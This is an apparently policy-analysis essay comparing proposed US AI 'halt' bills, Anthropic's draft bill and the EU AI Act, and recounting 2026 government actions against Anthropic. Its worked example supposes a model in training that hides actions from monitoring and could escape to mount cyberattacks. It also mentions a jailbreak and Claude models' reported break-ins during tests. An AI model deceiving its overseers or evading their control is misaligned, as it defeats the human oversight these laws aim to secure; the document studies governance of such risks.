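Suppose a company that already sells AI models is training its next one. The run will take 60 days and use 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate. It needs 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, which costs $4.8 million a day. The run crosses the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold on day 21 and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations on day 30.

On day 40, the monitoring software shows the model has begun to hide some of its actions. Safety staff think the model could carry out a very damaging cyberattack if it got onto the internet. It has not harmed anyone, and the executives decide to continue the training run.

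Under the FRONTIER Act, news of this could reach the government in two ways. The company must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official. A model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls counts as such an incident if it shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also employ a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures. If that body concludes that the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Secretary does not have to act on either warning.

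If the warning arrives on day 43, the Secretary could consult the Under Secretary and serve a provisional order the next day, with 16 days of training left. The order could stop both the run and the company's internal use of its checkpoints. The company would probably argue that a model confined to its own cluster threatens nobody yet. The Secretary could answer that evading the developer's control is one of the listed dangers and that the model has already begun to do so. The dispute would go first to the Secretary's own hearing officer, and a judge would not normally consider it until a final order, which might come as late as day 89.

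Under the Kill Switch Act, it is a covered incident if the model hid its actions from ordinary monitoring, but not if it did so in a test the staff had designed to catch such behaviour. If the staff believe the model could mount a cyberattack, that ability alone is not a covered incident either.

Even where the bill applies, the company has 15 days to report, so it could wait until day 55, when only five days of training remain. The Homeland Security Secretary could then consult the two other officials and order the company to stop running copies of the model. The Secretary's authority to stop the training itself would be doubtful if the run was still in pretraining. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, expect an answer within five days and challenge the order in the appeals court.

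If the same signs had appeared on day 20, neither secretary would clearly have had power over the run. It would have used about $96 million of computing, just short of one threshold, and 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well short of the other. The government's authority is weakest early in a run, when stopping would cost the company least.

In this example, only the FRONTIER Act clearly empowers someone to halt training before any harm occurs. Under both bills, the problem reaches the Secretary slowly compared with the pace of OpenAI's internal rule, under which the activity should stop if doubt remains unresolved after half an hour. A government order is more useful against a company that has seen the danger and will not stop than as a first response.

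### Consulting an official and needing consent

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary before making a preliminary determination, a final finding or a decision on lifting an order, but it states that none of these depends on the Under Secretary's "concurrence". The Secretary therefore has to ask for the Under Secretary's view but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement, and can still sign if the Under Secretary answers that the evidence is worthless.

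The Kill Switch Act has no such statement. It requires only that the Homeland Security Secretary act "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. In ordinary legal usage, this phrase gives neither of them a veto. If the drafters had wanted one, they could have written "with the approval of".

Consultation still has some legal force. A secretary who skipped it would break the law, and a court could set the order aside for that reason once it had the power to review it. Consultation also gives specialists a chance to catch a mistake and leaves a record of what the Secretary knew. It takes time, though, and neither bill makes an exception for an official who can't be reached. A phone call would presumably be enough, so delay is a smaller problem here than it was for the Roman senate when it was trying to get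 a messenger past Hannibal.

How much the advice counts in practice depends on who gives it. Roman consuls nearly always took the senate's advice, partly because the senate included former consuls who would still be there when the current consuls' year ended. The Under Secretary in the July text has no comparable standing. The Secretary appoints this official, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Even requiring the Under Secretary's consent would achieve little, because the Secretary could appoint someone who was sure to agree. In the revised outline that Faisal describes, the head of the AI security office is an assistant secretary whom the US Senate must confirm. This would make the adviser harder to handpick, though the adviser still could not veto an order.

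The two officials in the Kill Switch Act are in a stronger position, since they run their own organisations and do not owe their jobs to the Homeland Security Secretary. They cannot block an order, but either could complain to the president, who could tell the Secretary to drop it. If the Secretary expected this, the duty to consult might work much like a need for consent, even though the bill's text describes single-point authorisation.

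### Speed against the risks of one appointee

The best reason to let one official act alone is that a short halt costs little compared with the disasters these bills describe. In the worked example, idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. A three-day halt therefore costs $14.4 million, which is worth paying to prevent a $1 billion loss if the chance of that loss is above about 1.4 per cent. A 45-day halt costs $216 million, so the chance would have to be above about 22 per cent. These figures assume that the halt works. They also leave out deaths, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and the ground a company loses to its rivals, which would weaken it. But they support the FRONTIER Act's basic plan of requiring little evidence at first and more later.

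They also suggest that 45 days is too long for the first stage. Stopping a run over a weekend might be justified even if the secretary's preliminary judgements are wrong nine times out of ten, but keeping it stopped for six weeks on that basis would not be. The hearing is supposed to shorten the order when the evidence is poor, but the Secretary may take 30 days over it.

A second signature need not cause much delay. Two officials can confer in an hour, and most of the delay in the worked example comes from finding out about the danger. Supporters of the bills can answer that the second official may refuse, out of honest doubt or because the company has powerful friends, and so prevent the halt entirely. In 431 BC both consuls refused to name a dictator, although either could have done so alone.

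Critics have reason to worry about giving this power to one appointee. A commerce secretary need not know anything about AI, and part of the job is to promote American business. An administration could also halt a company for criticising it while leaving a rival with a similar model alone. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk has made this fear more realistic. A well-timed halt of a few weeks could make a company lose its lead even if a court later found the order baseless.

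The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give a basis for the order, tell Congress quickly and defend the evidence at a hearing. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order on that ground outside the procedure would be unenforceable. But an official could still use a different law and give a different reason. Section 8 could also interfere with the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills, because a shutdown under that act might rest partly on the same kind of risk. Adding an express reference to section 8 could fix the conflict.

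A Roman consul who named a dictator acquired a superior, and neither bill contains a similar check. A secretary who issues a halt order loses no authority and gains some control over one of the most valuable companies in the world. The order can only restrict work on a model and does not put the secretary in command of the company. But the secretary who declares the danger also runs the hearing and decides, at least at first, when the danger has passed.

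The opposite failure seems at least as likely. A president who opposes regulation can choose secretaries who will never use the power, and dismiss one who does. Passing both bills would create two officials who could order some kind of halt, but both serve the same president, so one political decision could keep them both from acting. Rome's two consuls had a similar weakness in 217 BC, when one army cut the city off from both of them. Neither bill makes anyone else responsible for acting if the Secretary does nothing.

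The bar on court review does the most to make an abusive order attractive, and the case for it is narrower than the case for speed. Its defenders can argue that, without it, a company with good lawyers might persuade a judge to suspend an order on the first afternoon, before anyone has explained the technical evidence, which could be disastrous if the danger is real. Congress could address that risk by letting a judge review the order while it stays in force and suspend it only after hearing the government's evidence. The Kill Switch Act does part of this. Its orders take effect without a judge's permission and a petition to the Secretary does not suspend them, but the company can go to the appeals court without waiting for a final order. Anthropic's draft bill would go further by requiring the government to convince a court before it could block a model.

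## Rules that require a second institution: Anthropic's draft US bill and the EU AI Act

The two July bills let a cabinet secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model. The 2024 EU AI Act gives the decision to the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose members formally decide as a group. Neither the draft bill nor the Act clearly covers a model that is still in training.

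### Anthropic's draft: Commerce asks and a judge decides

Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that blocking a model would require a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm thresholds are essentially those of the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) and mirror California law.

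The first warning would normally come from independent evaluators, who register with Commerce and periodically test a developer's models. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Commerce can then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model.

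The judge has an unusually demanding role. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce must make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the court decides every question "without deference" to either of them. The judge would decide afresh whether the model is dangerous, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the judge would check that Commerce's decision was lawful and reasoned. If the experts disagreed and the judge could not tell who was right, Commerce would lose.

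That could happen often. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the current science of risk assessment makes contested judgment calls about blocking models very hard to avoid. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still supports giving the government the power to block them. The draft puts the burden of proof on the side that wants to stop, so that side loses when the science cannot settle a question.

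The draft's test is harder to meet than the one in Anthropic's earlier proposal. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that the draft was meant to turn into legislative language. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the framework's test as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A risk can be significant without being imminent, so a model that might well cause a disaster in two years could meet the June test but fail the one in the October draft.

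It is less clear whether a judge could stop training. Press accounts describe a power to block a model's "release or use". But Bot Mutiny, following Politico, also reports that the draft forbids any *other* department, agency or officer to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The word "other" suggests that Commerce could ask the judge to suspend all three. The drafters probably meant this, since it would be odd to take the power over development away from everyone else without giving it to anyone. But a company with a run in progress could still argue that the judge's power doesn't cover training, so the bill should name training expressly.

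### The critics and the company's reply

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim reports that one of his objections is that the draft tells the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin is right about the imbalance, but it may matter less than it seems, because a judge who reached this step would already have found an imminent danger to dozens of lives or a billion dollars' worth of property and would be unlikely to ignore it. Still, a company's lawyers would argue that Congress had left out the other side on purpose, and adding a line that tells the court to weigh both harms would prevent that argument.

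The evaluators are a weaker point. They need no licence and can certify themselves, and the developer may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A developer could bring this about without bribery by hiring the least demanding evaluator for its next audit. Since Commerce may have no other way to see inside the company, a lenient evaluator could prevent a case from reaching the judge.

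Calvin also thinks the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Only Commerce could then take the matter to a judge. If it did nothing, no one else could step in, whereas Rome could turn to Marcellus when Laevinus left for Sicily.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so a court should apply "a meaningful standard", but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on state law, said that states should keep a role in regulating a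 company's capacity to shut down a model, and offered only further discussion on the burden of proof.

Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on any other agency suspending a model, unless the ban covers only suspensions that an agency justifies by catastrophic risk. In that case, an official could avoid the judge by giving a different reason, a loophole the FRONTIER Act also has.

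By the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for more than the draft offered. The essay that accompanied the delay to pretraining set out "an early outline" of legislation. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should be able to block both releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, through "a well-defined administrative process". This settles the doubt about whether Anthropic wants the power to cover training. The outline also drops the word "imminent". In an administrative process, an agency normally decides and a court reviews the decision afterwards, so Amodei may also have moved away from prior court approval, although the phrase is too general to prove it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a further change, that federal law should be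 mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. However, the outline is not a redrafted bill, so members of Congress cannot introduce it.

### How fast a judge can act

Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. The workplace law is a good comparison, but it supports the draft less than Cimino seems to think.

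Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Secretary can ask a federal district court to restrain a practice that could cause death or serious injury before the ordinary enforcement process could remove the danger. As Mowshowitz notes, the court can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, a worker injured by that failure can ask the court to compel the Secretary to seek one. Machiavelli wanted a rule like this for officials who refuse to act, after reading about the consuls of 431 BC.

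Federal courts can issue similar orders in most civil cases. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant a restraining order without notice if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Unless Anthropic's draft displaces this rule, Commerce could file in the morning and have an order by the evening. But the draft requires the judge to weigh the developer's losses and decide every technical question without deference, and a judge may not feel able to do that in an afternoon. A revised bill could remove this doubt by setting a lower standard of proof for the first few days.

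Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that frontier AI shouldn't be compared to workplace accidents. A court can sensibly balance harm against benefit for ordinary dangers, he argues, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue later. Congress chose that order for mines, although the Secretary of Labor needs a court's help to restrain a factory. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must order people out of the affected area at once, without asking a judge, and the operator can contest the order afterwards.

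Halts in mines are a better precedent for a short halt to AI training than for a long one. A mine operator can often repair a cracked roof or clear methane the same day, but fixing deceptive behavior in an AI model may take months.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

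A case might begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then investigate after informing the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives.

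The next two articles cover investigations. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the company by a set deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The Commission can also appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the powers that come closest to a halt order. The Commission may request that a company comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

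The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act attaches no such condition to a recall, which is far more drastic. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a recall without an evaluation. EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate, so a company would have a good case against such a recall. In an emergency, though, the literal reading might save weeks.

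Under the EU design, the Commission can also act without an alert from the panel, and neither the panel nor the Board can veto a measure, so the design is less of a joint authorisation than it appears. The panel and the Board have roughly the same standing as the officials an American secretary would have to consult under the July bills. Unlike a secretary, the Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, who take formal decisions by majority. They can delegate decisions, so a smaller group may handle a case in practice, but no single government appoints or can dismiss them all.

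### A recall does not stop a training run

Companies have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, except that models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules, including by fines, since August 2026. Its Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would amend the Act, but the proposed delays mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and did not change the date these powers began.

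Article 93 lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, which all concern the market, and does not mention training. Article 2 also excludes from the Act any research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. It is therefore very doubtful that the Commission could order a company to stop an unfinished training run.

The Commission reads the Act broadly. In its guidelines of July 2025, it treats a model's life as beginning with the main pretraining run and expects companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. The Act gives some support to this reading, since it refers to risks that may stem from a model's development. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither the guidelines nor the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI and others have signed, binds companies or courts.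 But it also calls the two documents the most authoritative reading available short of a court ruling, and the Commission has said it will enforce the law on the basis of its guidelines.

Even if a court accepted the Commission's reading, the ruling would establish that a company has duties during training, not that anyone has the power to stop the run. The Commission would most likely enforce those duties later, once the company released the model in Europe. It could then ask how the company had managed the risks during training and fine it for neglecting them. A company that expected this might train more carefully, but one that planned to use the model only for its own research in California, and never to sell it in Europe, would have little reason to do so.

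If a model is already on sale and still being trained, however, the Commission could argue that pausing the training would reduce the risk, and that it can therefore request a pause after an evaluation. No European court has ruled on this argument.

### From the first warning to a binding order

Anthropic's draft requires an evaluator who finds an imminent risk to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. If the assessment ends on 1 March, Commerce must have the report by 4 March. Press accounts of the draft mention no deadline for Commerce to file its petition or for the judge to decide it, so the order could come on 4 March or not at all. The assessment itself may cause the more serious delay, because the 72 hours start only when it ends. In the earlier example of a 60-day run, an evaluator who noticed something on day 40 and spent three weeks confirming it would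 report after the run had finished.

The EU rules set more time limits than the US draft but no final deadline. Suppose a model on the EU market seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid on Monday 1 March 2027. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must make a first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The Code's limit for other serious incidents ranges from five to 15 days, while the Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay". The Commission must then normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure. If the company reported on 3 March and the Commission wrote to it the same day, the Commission could normally impose a measure from about 17 March. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Act sets no limit on how long an alert, an information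 request or an evaluation may take.

The AI Act gives the Commission no separate power to order temporary measures against general-purpose models while it investigates, although the EU's Digital Services Act gives it that power over large online platforms. The Commission may not need one, since it can request a recall without first proving that the company broke the law. But officials who want to act quickly would have to defend a measure that sounds permanent on early evidence, and some would prefer to wait.

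A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure only after it is imposed, and the measure stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. The court's president can suspend it urgently, even before hearing the Commission, but the company must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales seldom qualify, because money can usually compensate for them. A company can reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, which postpones nearly all court review until there is a final order, but suspension is hard to win.

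### When a second approval is worth its delay

Requiring a second institution to approve a halt means fewer safe runs are stopped by mistake, but more dangerous runs continue. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an official would stop 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 10 per cent of safe ones, and that a judge is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of the official. If both must agree, they stop 81 per cent of dangerous runs (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 per cent of safe ones (0.1 × 0.1).

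If five of 100 alarms are real, adding the judge spares 8.55 safe runs on average and lets through 0.45 more dangerous ones. If each missed danger causes a $1 billion loss, the extra misses cost $450 million. At the earlier example's $4.8 million a day, avoiding the 8.55 halts saves about $123 million if each would have lasted three days, and about $1.85 billion if each would have lasted 45. The savings exceed the cost of the extra misses when the halts would have lasted more than about eleven days.

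This calculation is too rough to justify writing eleven days into a statute. A $10 billion loss would move the balance point to about 110 days, while counting the halted company's loss of competitive position would shorten it. The calculation also ignores the time the judge takes. Still, prior approval is hardest to justify for a halt of a few days and easiest to justify for one of several weeks, and that pattern depends little on the exact figures. Anthropic's draft, as critics describe it, applies the same demanding test to both.

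The least realistic assumption is that mistakes are independent. A judge would rely heavily on what Commerce and the company presented, and Commerce might rely on an evaluator whom the company had chosen. If the evaluator missed the danger, Commerce and the judge would probably miss it too. In practice, the draft may therefore need all three to recognise a real danger, and if each did so 90 per cent of the time, all three would do so in only about 73 per cent of cases.

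A judge protects against deliberate abuse better than these figures imply. An administration can replace a secretary who asks for evidence, but not a federal judge. The judge would also have to give reasons that an appeals court could check, which the augurs of 327 BC never had to do. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That is probably true, and it makes the company's view of how much protection developers need less reliable. But a company that the government has treated arbitrarily may also have noticed a real danger.

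American law has already combined speed with judicial review in film censorship. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that could ban films before they were shown. The Supreme Court held that a censor could hold back a film only for a brief, fixed period before going to court. The censor had to prove its case there, and the judge had to decide promptly. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI model counts as speech, so the ruling may not apply to one. The same procedure would still address much of what both sides said about Anthropic's draft, because Commerce could stop a model at once and the company would not have to wait 45 days for a judge.

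## What US officials did in 2026 without a halt law

While Congress and the companies argued over who should be able to halt a model, two cabinet secretaries used older laws against Anthropic, a frontier developer. In February and March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth shut the company out of military contracts by calling it a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company took both offline worldwide. There is no public evidence that either measure stopped a training run, but both show how American officials act against an AI company when they don't need anyone else's consent.

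### A deadline, two posts and a four-page memo

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either use.

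According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth met the company on 24 February and gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. In Rome, Servilius Ahala had likewise threatened to use his power to name a dictator.

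Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with the company, and that the decision was final.

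The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower. It rested on two laws about buying technology, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under section 3252, Hegseth could exclude Anthropic from sensitive military systems, but he had no power to stop other agencies from using Claude or contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

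Section 3252 is a case of single-point authorisation, but the secretary must first consult other officials, find in writing that no gentler measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. In this case the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth posted that the decision was "final". The record did not show which gentler measures the Pentagon had considered, and the government later conceded procedural errors. On 4 March Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

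An adviser can do little good once the person asking for advice has announced a decision. The July bills have the same weakness because they require only consultation. Congress could reduce it by making an order invalid unless written advice came first.

### The Pentagon's argument

The government's best argument, whatever Anthropic's motives, is that an army cannot rely on a supplier that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, and that elected leaders should decide how the country fights. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, and that the Pentagon could not see inside the model to check. He later said that at one meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to the restrictions. He also cited an executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The government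 added that Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though that agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government produced no contrary evidence and instead made a narrower argument, that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model before delivering it. This argument is stronger, because each new model replaces the last one and testing can miss hidden behaviour. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust, which the Pentagon based mainly on the company's increasing hostility in the press.

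### Why the courts divided

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, did not cover Anthropic.

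The government had argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had cared about the criticism. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations, since officials who feared sabotage would hardly have been close to signing a contract. Hegseth may also have used the designation to get the restrictions removed. That would be hard bargaining rather than retaliation, but it would still not address the danger for which Congress wrote section 3252.

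On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under the 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. They found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

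The majority also read the 2018 law broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Under those definitions, neither word requires a bad motive, so the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

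The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2018 law refers to "any person", while section 3252 refers to an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive and whether Anthropic had a fair hearing, although they were looking at the same few weeks, and the wording does not explain that. They seem to have differed mainly in how far they would trust the executive on national security.

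In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. If a developer asked a court to suspend a halt order, the court would similarly weigh the developer's lost income against a possible catastrophe.

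Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. After the preliminary rulings in the spring split the same way, MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could work with Anthropic.

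None of these measures restricted what Anthropic could train, but the company told the California court that together they could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That is far more than the $216 million cost of idle hardware in the earlier example of a 45-day halt. An official who can threaten a loss that large could probably persuade a company to stop a run "voluntarily", without making any finding about the model. No official is known to have tried this.

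### Two models offline in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was a recently released model for general use, and Mythos 5 was a related model with fewer safeguards for selected users. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for every customer. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

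Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

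The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce also treated using a model as receiving an export, although users receive only answers, not the model's parameters. The department could reply that rivals do collect huge numbers of answers and train their own models on them. That may not be enough in law, because the same regulations allow a company in the United States to give a foreigner compiled software, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

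Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that it had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, Lutnick had some reason to think that a gentler approach would not work.

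Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick averted a serious danger or ordered an unnecessary halt. Later in the summer, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude models. These suggest that officials were right to take Claude's hacking ability seriously, although the break-ins happened during tests and did not involve a customer's jailbreak.

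Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary export licence applications, so Commerce needed less outside agreement to cut off the model than to license an ordinary export. By Anthropic's count, the model had hundreds of millions of users.

On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence, his legal authority and the conditions for lifting the restriction. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who both signed the letter, introduced separate halt bills five weeks later.

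In practice, Lutnick made the decisions. On 26 June, after negotiations with Anthropic, he let more than 100 American companies and agencies, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the terms "should circumstances change". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. By then, Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Axios could not establish how the original concern had been resolved.

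The restriction lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, only a week before it ended. Even Lin's first order against the Pentagon, which was quick for a court, came 27 days after Hegseth's post. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has good reason to negotiate instead, and the official can obtain promises without defending the order in court. A right to sue gives little protection against an order this short unless a judge can hear the case within days.

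Lutnick's letter came closer to a halt order than Hegseth's designation did, since it barred some of Anthropic's staff from using the models inside the company. But it restricted access rather than training, so Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept training. Export law is therefore poorly suited to stopping a run whose danger is unrelated to foreign access.

### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

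On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order directs the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests that identify models with advanced hacking abilities. It invites the developers of those models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

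On paper, the order gives officials no power to delay anything, because a developer can decline to take part. If a developer agrees, its model's release may be delayed for up to 30 days, while training and internal use continue. By then the model has usually finished most of its training, so the review comes too late to stop the training run.

Lutnick's letter made the invitation harder to refuse. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. By then, according to Axios, OpenAI had been through government reviews of its own model and called them unsustainable. The administration could fairly say that a quick review before launch is better than withdrawing a model afterwards, as it had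 just done with Fable, but a developer that expects an export ban if it declines has little choice.

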